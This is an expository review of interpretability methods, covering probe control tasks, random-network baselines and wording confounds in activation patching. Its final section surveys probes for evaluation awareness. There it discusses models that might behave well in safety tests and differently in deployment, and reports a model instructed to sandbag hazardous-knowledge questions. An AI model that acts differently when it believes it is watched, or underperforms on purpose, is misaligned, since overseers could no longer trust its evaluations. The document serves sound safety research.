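Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control task for probes that identify a word's part of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. The model cannot have learned these tags from language, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

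On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% with real tags and 71.2% with random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise.

Selectivity also changed which layer looked best. These are the results for the linear probe:

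| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in layer 1, so the probe can use a word's identity to predict its part of speech. Layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't prove that it contains more grammatical information. Accuracy on random tags was 6 points lower than in layer 1, while accuracy on real tags was almost the same, and a layer that only made words harder to tell apart could produce the same pattern.

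*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48% on such a task, which would make it the least selective method compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Random tags depend entirely on which word is present, and the activations contain that information, so a high control score can reflect the activations as well as the probe.

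Researchers can also design random labels to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. On the scale used, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

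### Random networks as a null model

A researcher can randomise the network instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested.

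The paper proposes running the full analysis on copies of the network with random weights, which cannot have learned the property. With B random networks, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The paper applies this test to probes in three experiments, each with 100 random networks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on random networks.

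Random networks do so well because they still give different words different activations. A probe can then learn which words tend to occur in positive reviews, even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did clearly better than this baseline only towards the end of the network. With guessing as the baseline, all the layers would have appeared to contribute information that was already in the embeddings.

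This test also needs a correction for the number of layers. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks. Recording the best layer's score in each random network, as in the max-statistic test, would avoid the need for a Bonferroni correction.

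Interventions can also succeed in random networks. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear map in distributed alignment search with a flexible non-linear one. The map converts an activation into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of these between two prompts, and the map converts the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the map to make the patched model behave like a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. In randomly initialised Pythia models, the patched model matched the algorithm's answers in up to 100% of runs.

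These networks could not do the task at all. The map learned to produce the right answers by exploiting differences between their activations. It failed on test prompts with names not seen in training, so testing on new names would have exposed the problem. Linear maps were more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task.

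The choice of map also changed a finding about layers. Sutter and colleagues studied a three-layer network that receives four inputs and decides whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. The match with the algorithm was much worse in the third layer when they used linear maps, but nearly perfect in every layer when they used non-linear ones. The third layer therefore still contained the information, but in a form that a linear map could not isolate.

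Ordinary activation patching trains no map, but some of its results also come from the architecture. In the sweep over the John and Mary sentence, a GPT-2 small with random weights would give the same 108 zeros and the same 1 in the final cell, as long as its two unpatched outputs differed.

### Whether a random network is too weak a comparison

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar" and lists stricter alternatives. Researchers can randomise only one block of layers to see what that block adds, use a partly trained version of the model to see what later training adds, or shuffle the labels.

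Comparing a layer with a random network can also understate what the layer has learned. A linear probe for parts of speech was only 0.3 points more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network, but Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on the untrained network relies much more on recognising individual words.

The more serious objection is that outperforming a random network does not show what the trained network has learned. Suppose a researcher compares harmful requests about weapons with harmless ones about cooking. A trained model that represents only the topic could outperform every random network, and the researcher might mistakenly report that it represents harm. Randomising a block or using a partly trained model would not reveal the mistake, because the prompts would still differ in topic.

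The max-statistic test and bootstrap samples don't help with this either, because the topic can produce an effect at the same layer in sample after sample. Adding more prompts of the same kind would only make the p-value smaller.

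## How wording differences turn into layer effects

A researcher who compares harmful requests about weapons with harmless ones about cooking can end up with the wrong layer as well as the wrong property. The argument has three premises:

1. The two sets of prompts differ in the property and also in their wording.
2. Both differences change the model's activations, by amounts that vary with depth.
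3. A patch copies both differences at once, so the measured curve across layers is a mixture of the two.

It follows that the curve may peak at a layer where the property has little or no effect. In this invented model with four layers, the two contributions simply add up:

| Layer | Wording | Property | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

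The measured effect peaks at layer 1, where the property contributes nothing. The property's contribution peaks at layer 3, but the researcher sees only the last column. Suppose another team studies the same property with prompts whose wording differs half as much. Their measured effects at layers 1 to 4 would be 4.5, 4, 5.5 and 3.5, which peak at layer 3. The two teams would report different peak layers even though the model processes the property identically in both experiments.

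Real contributions may interact rather than add up, as model components do. A model might treat the word "explosive" as a sign of harm only in a request for instructions. The property's contribution would then depend on the wording, and subtracting the wording column would not recover it. The model also has to work out the property from the words, so in the early layers it may be unclear which column an effect belongs in. The argument holds even if contributions interact, because it depends only on the wording effect changing with depth.

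### Word form and meaning at different depths

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) gives evidence that the trace of wording changes with depth. Ait Hou and Hwa started from neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated concepts, such as lenders and riversides. Such a neuron may just respond to the word "bank", though researchers often take it as evidence that the model has compressed several concepts into one unit.

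To separate the two explanations, they compared pairs of sentences in four conditions:

| Condition | Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lemma (SL) | Same | Same | "Bank" for a lender in both sentences |
| Polysemy (PS) | Same | Different | "Bank" for a lender, "bank" for a riverside |
| Synonym (SYN) | Different | Same | "Bank" and "lender" |
| Cross-lemma (CL) | Different | Different | "Bank" and "apple" |

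They tested 407 nouns and verbs, 251 of which had a usable synonym, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured the cosine similarity between the MLP neurons' activations at the two words in each pair. At every layer of every model, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

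They summarise the gap with a ratio:

R = (PS − SYN) / (SL − CL)

If the contributions of word form and meaning are additive, R is 0 when the two are equal and 1 when word form accounts for all the similarity. At 0.5, word form contributes three times as much as meaning. The contributions were close to additive here, with an interaction term below 0.04 in every model. The last column below is calculated from R under that assumption.

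| Model | R at the first layer | Lowest R at any layer reported | Word form's contribution relative to meaning's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.735 | 0.290 | 6.5 times, falling to 1.8 |
| BERT-base | 0.662 | 0.209 | 4.9 times, falling to 1.5 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.913 | 0.288 | 22 times, falling to 1.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.911 | 0.250 | 21 times, falling to 1.7 |

The decline isn't always smooth. In LLaMA-2-13B, R rose from 0.262 at layer 10 to 0.476 at layer 20, then fell to 0.261 at the last layer. The overall pattern still resembles the invented example, in which wording dominates in the early layers and is less dominant later.

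But similar activations don't necessarily have similar effects on the output. Ait Hou and Hwa also replaced selected neurons' activations with their averages. In models of up to 345 million parameters, doing this to neurons that distinguish a word's meanings changed the output three to five times as much as doing it to neurons that ignore them. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. A large trace of word form in the activations may therefore produce a smaller patching effect than the table suggests. Ait Hou and Hwa also measured activations at the word itself, where its form is probably most prominent, so the balance between form and meaning could be different at the last token of a prompt.

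### An early and a late peak

Wording could explain a difference between layers that Venkatesh (2026) reports in *Negative Before Positive*. Venkatesh ran three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on sentences with good news, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", and bad news, with "rejected from" in place of "accepted into". Venkatesh then patched activations from both into a run on the same neutral sentence, "I just received an email about my PhD program today." The score compared the model's next-token predictions for words such as "congratulations" with those for words such as "sorry" and "okay". Patching from bad news had its largest effect at 14–27% of the model's depth, and patching from good news at 53–66%.

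The shared neutral sentence keeps the topic constant. In 69% to 85% of the pairs, depending on the model, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it, so topic alone cannot explain the responses. But a model that reacted to "accepted" and "rejected" merely as words would show the same pattern. Venkatesh acknowledges that the early peak may simply arise because words like "rejected" and "failed" are more distinctive than the words for good outcomes and need less context to recognise.

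Suppose that in the invented model the property contributes 0, 1, 4 and 3 at layers 1 to 4 for both kinds of news. The wording contributes 9, 6, 3 and 1 for bad news, as before, but only 1, 1, 0 and 0 for good news. Bad news then peaks at layer 1, while good news has total effects of 1, 2, 4 and 3 and peaks at layer 3, entirely because of the difference in wording.

Venkatesh found the same split in prompts about academia and in prompts about personal life, so a few academic words are unlikely to be responsible. But each domain has its own words for bad news, and these may all be distinctive.

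### Why patching near the input almost always works

Part of the curve follows from how a transformer works, regardless of the wording. In the John and Mary sentence, restoring the embedding of the one changed name must give an effect of exactly 1. The same holds for any two prompts of equal length if, before the first layer, the researcher patches every position where they differ, whether the prompts differ in harmfulness, topic or spelling.

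A few layers later, other positions already contain information from the original tokens. The patch doesn't remove that information, so the effect usually falls. A large effect near the input therefore gives almost no evidence about where the model computes a property.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, prove a related result for patches that span all layers. Their prompts label example sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", and the model must label a new sentence. They swapped the two labels throughout a prompt and patched the label tokens' keys and values. In an attention head, a token's key determines how strongly other positions attend to it, and its value is the information they receive.

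If a researcher replaces the keys and values of all label tokens, in every layer, with those from the swapped prompt, the model will give the same answer as it does on the swapped prompt. The other positions contain the same tokens in both prompts, so they start with the same activations. In the first layer, they attend to one another and to the replaced keys and values, all of which match the swapped run, so their outputs match it too. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the answer. It doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it also holds for a model with random weights and for tokens unrelated to the task.

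In Qwen3-4B, this patch reproduced the full effect of swapping the labels, a change of −7.18 nats in the model's preference for the right label. (A nat is a unit of log probability, and a change of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) Gao and Gao treat the match only as a check that their code works. They learned more from patching only the values in layers 21 to 29, which accounted for 86% of the effect, a result the proof doesn't guarantee.

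For a similar reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids patching the residual stream at all positions at once, which it calls uninformative. Such a patch replaces the model's whole state, so the effect is 1 at every layer.

As attention passes information along, the patching effect moves from the changed tokens to the end of the prompt. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) shows this in smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. When a word in the reasoning decided the answer, the effect of patching that word faded in the later layers. Patching the tokens just before the answer began to have an effect at similar depths.

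The depth of this shift gives some information about the model, but less than a heatmap may suggest. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) examines how a model chooses between its prior knowledge and what the prompt states. Patching the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B showed that the choice was complete after layer 16, but further experiments were needed to find that attention in layers 13 to 16 had brought in the information.

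Near the last layer, a patch at the final position copies a nearly finished answer. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patches from layer 51 onwards made the model output the donor's answer without transferring the hidden variable under study. A strong effect can therefore come from copying the question near the first layer or the answer near the last.

The curve can also rise instead of falling. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, patched an ambiguous word such as "bank" from one context into another. The token is the same in both, so copying it near the input changes nothing. They counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the donor context:

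| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

Some of the early overlap existed without a patch, because the pairs could share up to 40% of their most likely tokens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports a similar case in its study of instructions not to use a certain word. Patching a single position in layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect, because later layers could still read the instruction at other positions.

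The curve should therefore fall when the patched tokens differ and rise when they are the same. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, interpret a falling curve as a finding about style. They had GPT-4 rewrite requests for emails and job applications in two versions, one with more of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe" and "don't you think?", and one with fewer. They patched between the versions in Llama-3.2-3B and measured the change in next-token probabilities using KL divergence. The change was largest at layer 0 (6.57), stayed near 6.5 up to layer 7, and fell to 5.44 by layer 22.

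They conclude that the style effects operate through "concrete, localizable representations in the early layers of the network". But replacing the differing tokens near the input would produce a large early effect for almost any pair of prompts. To link these layers to style, they would need to show that rewrites that differ in something other than style produce a different curve.

### A Stroop-style experiment with matched prompts

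In the Stroop task from psychology, people name the ink colour of a printed word, which they find harder when the word names another colour. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) adapts the idea to language models and controls wording much more tightly than the studies above.

One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor", so the model should prefer "forest", the target, to "hospital", the distractor. A neutral prompt replaces "doctor" with a bland word such as "class" in both places and keeps the same target and distractor. The score is the log probability of the target minus that of the distractor. Interference is the neutral prompt's score minus the original prompt's score. For this item, interference in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was 16.78 − 8.03 = 8.75 nats.

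Wang tested 176 redefinitions in four prompt formats on 11 models, averaging over six neutral words for each item. Average interference was positive in every model, from 1.31 to 2.71 nats. It also varied with the kind of redefinition:

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Items | Average interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "Small" means "big" | 80 | 1.16 |
| Technical meaning | "Thread" means "process" | 30 | 2.54 |
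| Another sense or entity | "Jaguar" means "car" | 30 | 2.66 |
| Arbitrary | "Doctor" means "forest" | 36 | 3.97 |

Each additional nat of preference for the distractor, measured without any redefinition, predicted 0.114 nats more interference. For antonyms alone, the slope was 0.026 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The patching experiment used antonyms in five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, with 32 items in four models and 14 in the fifth. The two prompts had the same number of tokens and differed only in the defined word and its repetition in the question. Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt into the other prompt at these two positions and at the target word in the definition. The results for each model come from the layer where patching all three positions worked best. The table gives the normalised effect, with the neutral prompt as the clean prompt.

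| Model | Layer | Defined word and question word | All three words | All three, but target word from another item | All three from another item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 0.89 | 0.99 | −4.26 | −4.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 15 | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.62 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.69 | 1.05 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 3 | 0.68 | 1.04 | −2.43 | −2.27 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 0.87 | 1.06 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

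Adding the target word to the patch always helped. The gain persisted on items that Wang had not used to choose the layer, averaging between 0.11 and 0.39 across models. Because the token is the same in both prompts, the patch must transfer information from the rest of the prompt that is stored at the word's position.

The layer numbers are harder to interpret. In three of the five models, the best layer was 2 or 3, where patching the two differing words is almost the same as replacing them in the prompt. By then, the activations at "big" probably already contain some information from "small", which patching that position as well would remove. Wang points out that patching the two differing words alone can recover much of the score if the researcher chooses a layer near the input. A best layer of 3 is therefore weak evidence that the model handles redefinitions at that layer.

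Patching one word at a time gave results that fit this explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovery was −2.46 with only the defined word patched and −2.35 with only the question word patched. Replacing just the first "small" roughly creates a prompt that defines "thing" as "big" and then asks for a synonym of "small". The ordinary answer, "tiny", is now correct, so the target becomes even less likely by comparison. In OLMo-1B, however, the same patches gave recoveries of only −0.02 and −0.58.

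The donors from other items are a weaker control than they look, because those items usually had a different target. Swapping in another item's target word reduced recovery in all 142 cases, but copying "cold" over "big" near the input is almost the same as changing the definition to "small means cold", which should make "big" less likely. The logit for "big" fell by 7.7 to 16.9 with the wrong target word. With the right one, it changed by less than 2 in four models and fell by 7.0 in the fifth.

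Wang acknowledges that separating the target word's identity from its link to the defined word would require a donor with the same target. Even though the prompts were this closely matched, the control added a wording difference.

### Kinds of wording difference

In a comparison between harmful and harmless requests, confounds could come from several features of the text:

| Difference | How it might arise |
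|---|---|
| Topic words | The harmful requests mention weapons, and the harmless ones mention food |
| Style | The harmful requests are blunt, and the harmless ones are polite |
| Format | The harmful requests are exam questions with lettered options, and the harmless ones are chat messages |
| Length | The harmful requests include a long background story |
| Token frequency | The harmful requests contain rare chemical names |
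| Position | The important word comes last in the harmful requests and first in the harmless ones |

Wording differences often occur together. One of Van Koevering and Field's requests, for a sailing instructor's cover letter, is 64 words long in the version with more hedges and 18 in the other. Readers also rated the hedged rewrites less realistic, at 3.35 out of 5 compared with 4.33. A layer that seems to respond to hedging might therefore be responding to length or artificial phrasing. Unequal length also makes it unclear which positions to patch. *Temporal Preference Concepts* matches the section headings in its two prompts and estimates corresponding positions between them, so some patches may pair words with different roles.

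Format alone can change a result substantially. In Wang's experiment, the same redefinitions caused 3.46 nats of interference in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the prompt presented them as rules of a game, but −0.32 when it presented them as terms in a technical document. Wording could also explain the lower interference for antonyms, because the antonym prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word while the others asked for "a word related to" it. In a regression that controlled for format and several other factors, a tenfold difference in frequency between target and distractor was associated with a difference of 0.65 nats in interference.

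Scott and colleagues checked the role of position by comparing the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median cosine distance between the word's two activations was 0.223, compared with 0.546 for ambiguous words used with different meanings. Reordering therefore produced about 40% as much distance without changing the word's meaning, which is too little to explain the whole distance for ambiguous words.

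Researchers can measure many of these differences before running a model. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests language models for human illusions about time, compares its two sets of passages on 15 measures, including length, word frequency, sentiment and sentence structure.

### Why intervening does not remove the confound

Probes and patches start from the same thing, the difference between two sets of activations:

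difference = part due to the property + part due to the wording

If the wording always varies with the property, a difference-in-means probe and a patch both include the difference caused by wording, as in the earlier example of prompts that differ in length.

Van Koevering and Field's probe distinguished the two writing styles with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5, and they regard the strong patching effects in the early layers as support for the probe result. Longer prompts or artificial phrasing could have produced both results, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

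Patching is a causal method, but it transfers every difference between the prompts at once, so it can't show which difference caused the effect. Similarly, a randomised trial of a pill that contains both a painkiller and caffeine can show that the pill helps patients feel better, but not which ingredient helped.

One advantage of patching over probing is that it ignores wording differences that don't affect the output. In *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested probes on sentences such as "The chef melted the butter" and "The chef caused the butter to melt", the second of which suggests something less direct. In DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, a probe distinguished such sentences perfectly in layers 4 to 11. But probes also reached 87.5% to 97.5% accuracy when the longer sentence used verbs such as "wanted" or "watched",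 which have no such implication. Butnaru and colleagues conclude that the original probe had mostly detected sentence structure. When they asked DeBERTa whether the sentences implied a direct or an unusual method, its output was "neutral" in all 188 cases. Patching between the two forms would probably not have changed that output, so the difference in structure that the probe detected would have had no effect.

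Sometimes wording hardly affects the output. When Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with one from the other class, such as a complaint instead of a compliment, the model's preference for the right label fell by 2.87 nats. When they used a different sentence of the same class and length, it changed by only 0.08 nats, and no patch from that prompt changed it by more than 0.06.

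## Whether probes detect being tested or the look of a test

Research on evaluation awareness, a language model's internal sense that someone is testing it, has run into most of the problems described so far. A model that has it might behave well during safety tests and differently in deployment (ordinary use). Asking a model whether it is being tested can bias the answer by raising the idea of testing, so several groups have looked for evaluation awareness in the model's activations instead.

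Researchers usually build a difference-in-means probe at each layer from two sets of prompts, one that announces a test and one that suggests deployment. They then score new prompts with the probe and compute the standard measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Researchers usually report the result for the best layer.

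Like other probing results, a high AUROC is only correlational evidence. To find out whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering (adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs).

### The original finding

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They built a probe from each of six sets of prompts at every layer, making 480 probes, and scored them on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a collection of prompts labelled as testing or deployment.

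Nguyen and colleagues built their preferred probe from questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no". It reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had found a meaningful representation of evaluation. It also classified most prompts in three of four deception tests as test-like, which suggested that models might recognize such tests.

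However, the prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and it misclassified some users' maths questions as tests because they resembled benchmark items. When the researchers told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The researchers suggest that the model did not use these representations to underperform.

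### Crossing context with format

Test prompts are often multiple-choice questions or short maths problems, while deployment prompts are usually chat messages. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format with four datasets:

- Bench-Eval contains questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- Casual-Deploy contains the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations.
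- Bench-Deploy contains the same kind of user requests, which another language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- Casual-Eval contains the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

The median benchmark question was 248 characters long and the median user message 113, so Devbunova selected 1,076 user messages with a similar spread of lengths to the benchmark questions. A standard probe was trained only to separate Bench-Eval from Casual-Deploy, and a paired probe was trained on all four datasets. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

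| Dataset | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench-Eval | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual-Eval | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Bench-Deploy | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual-Deploy | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe sorted the prompts almost entirely by format at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. Formal language was not responsible, since the probe classified almost no user messages as evaluation when the rewriting model gave them an academic tone but no benchmark layout. With both the tone and the layout, it classified 88–91% as evaluation. Some rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the error rate on Bench-Deploy from 55–70% to 94–95%.

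How the model itself classified these prompts is less clear. A multiple-choice question looks like a test even if it began as a user's request, and the model has no information about the question's origin. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue may contain nothing to suggest a test. A probe that perfectly tracked the model's own classification could therefore produce the same four percentages as the standard probe. The experiment shows that the standard probe cannot distinguish context from format, but it can't show that the model doesn't represent context.

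The paired probe's success is equally hard to interpret. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same sources, so it may have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues, which are also shorter than the other prompts.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to classify the crossed prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with 0.714 for the best model on ordinary transcripts. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test.

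They also tried probes on ten Gemma models, using directions built from separate prompts. The best layers scored between 0.631 and 0.752 on the crossed dataset, so the activations may contain more information about context than the models' answers do. But the researchers chose the best layers using the same prompts they scored them on, and the average over all layers was 0.459 to 0.601.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

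A researcher who builds a probe has to choose how to word the announcement of a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this choice matters. Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as deployment, and combined them into 36 pairs, called wrappers. The task text inside them was byte-for-byte identical.

Each wrapper gave one direction per layer, and Noël scored each direction on the SAD prompts. A model's score was the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7. Here are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three wrappers. All three wrappers announce the test as a trial monitored by human supervisors and differ only in the deployment introduction.

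| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

B stands for billions of parameters, and the correlation uses the logarithm of model size. One researcher could conclude from the first row that larger models are more aware of tests, and another could conclude the opposite from the third. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

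Correlations based on four models are fragile. The −0.82 comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly equal scores. Even if the sign of every trend were random, there would be an 83% chance of finding both signs for each of the six test introductions, as Noël did. Better evidence that each wrapper has a fairly stable trend of its own comes from splitting the SAD prompts into halves and recalculating the trends on each. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after adjusting for the smaller number of prompts.

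Positive and negative trends also both appeared across six Qwen3 models and across four OLMo-2 models, but positive trends were more common there, at 67% of wrappers for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. A researcher who tested OLMo-2 with one randomly chosen wrapper would usually find that scores rise with model size.

The directions also differed between wrappers. Two directions built from the same wrapper with different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wrappers averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first similarity is high largely by design, because each direction comes from subtracting two prompts that share a task, which removes most of the task's influence. A single task is therefore enough to recover a wrapper's direction almost exactly.

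A cosine of 0.37 is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all wrappers, 39.9% to the test introduction and 31.5% to the deployment introduction. The common part might represent evaluation, or vocabulary that the test introductions share, such as words for monitoring and assessment. This experiment cannot separate the two.

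### How much of the score belongs to the model

Generalizability theory estimates how much each source of variation contributes to a score, such as the student, the question and the examiner in an essay mark. Noël applied it to the four Qwen2.5 models and found that differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much more came from the interaction between model and wrapper, meaning that the models ranked differently under different wrappers. The smallest model scored highest under 11 wrappers and the largest under 14.

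The theory also predicts how reliably a study would rank the models if it averaged over k wrappers and n blocks of prompts:

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×wrapper / k + V_model×prompts / n + V_rest / kn)

Each V is a variance. A reliability of 1 means the study measures only differences between models. If we set V_model to 1, Noël's results imply a V_model×wrapper of about 47 and a V_model×prompts of about 3.5. With one wrapper and unlimited prompts, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 47) ≈ 0.02. With unlimited wrappers and Noël's four blocks of prompts, it is 1 / (1 + 3.5/4) ≈ 0.53. Adding prompts therefore barely raises reliability unless the researcher also adds wrappers.

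Noël suggests that about nine wrappers would give the conventional reliability of 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores imply. With the smaller differences measured here, no number of wrappers would reach 0.80 without more prompts.

These estimates are rough because they rest on four models. The model's share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. That share also depends on how varied the wrappers are, and Noël chose them to be varied. Noël responds that the correlations in two published studies, each with its own wording, both fall within the range that the 36 wrappers produced.

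Some of the variation came from details that papers rarely report. Noël tried 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published descriptions but differing in choices such as which tokens to leave out of the average. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

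### A direction without content

The scoring prompts also have a wording problem. The test prompts in SAD are multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. "Choice" and "would" pointed to a test, while "write" and "message" pointed to deployment. Length alone gave 0.595, so Nguyen and colleagues could not have found the problem with their length check. The classifier scored higher than the probe, but that doesn't make it the better detector, because it learned from the SAD labels and the probe did not. Still, any direction that responds to format has a good chance of scoring well on these prompts.

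This also weakens a finding by Nayan and colleagues. They rewrote SAD prompts in ways that lowered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the rewrites changed the model's answers but left its representation of evaluation intact. The rewrites in this comparison only added instructions before or after the original text. Multiple-choice questions kept their format, so a probe that detected format would also have continued to perform well.

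To find out how well a meaningless direction scores, Noël adapted the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for trained probes. The starting point was a published set of 204 questions, each with two opposite answers. If a and b are the activations for the two answers to question i, the direction is:

d = (1/204) × Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

In the published direction, every s is +1. In the control, each s is +1 or −1 at random, so the direction no longer points consistently from one answer to the other. The questions, the averaging and the choice of the best layer stay the same.

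These content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, while the control averaged 0.220 with one of the two prompt layouts Noël used and 0.203 with the other. For the 0.5B model, the published score of 0.211 was clearly above the control with one layout (0.148) but not the other (0.206). No model's published score exceeded its control by two standard deviations with both layouts.

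Noël does not conclude that the published directions carry no information about evaluation. A direction could carry such information and still score no better than the control, because the scoring prompts differ in so many other ways. The problem also extends beyond evaluation awareness. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, some of them involving refusal of harmful requests, only three scores beat their control by two standard deviations.

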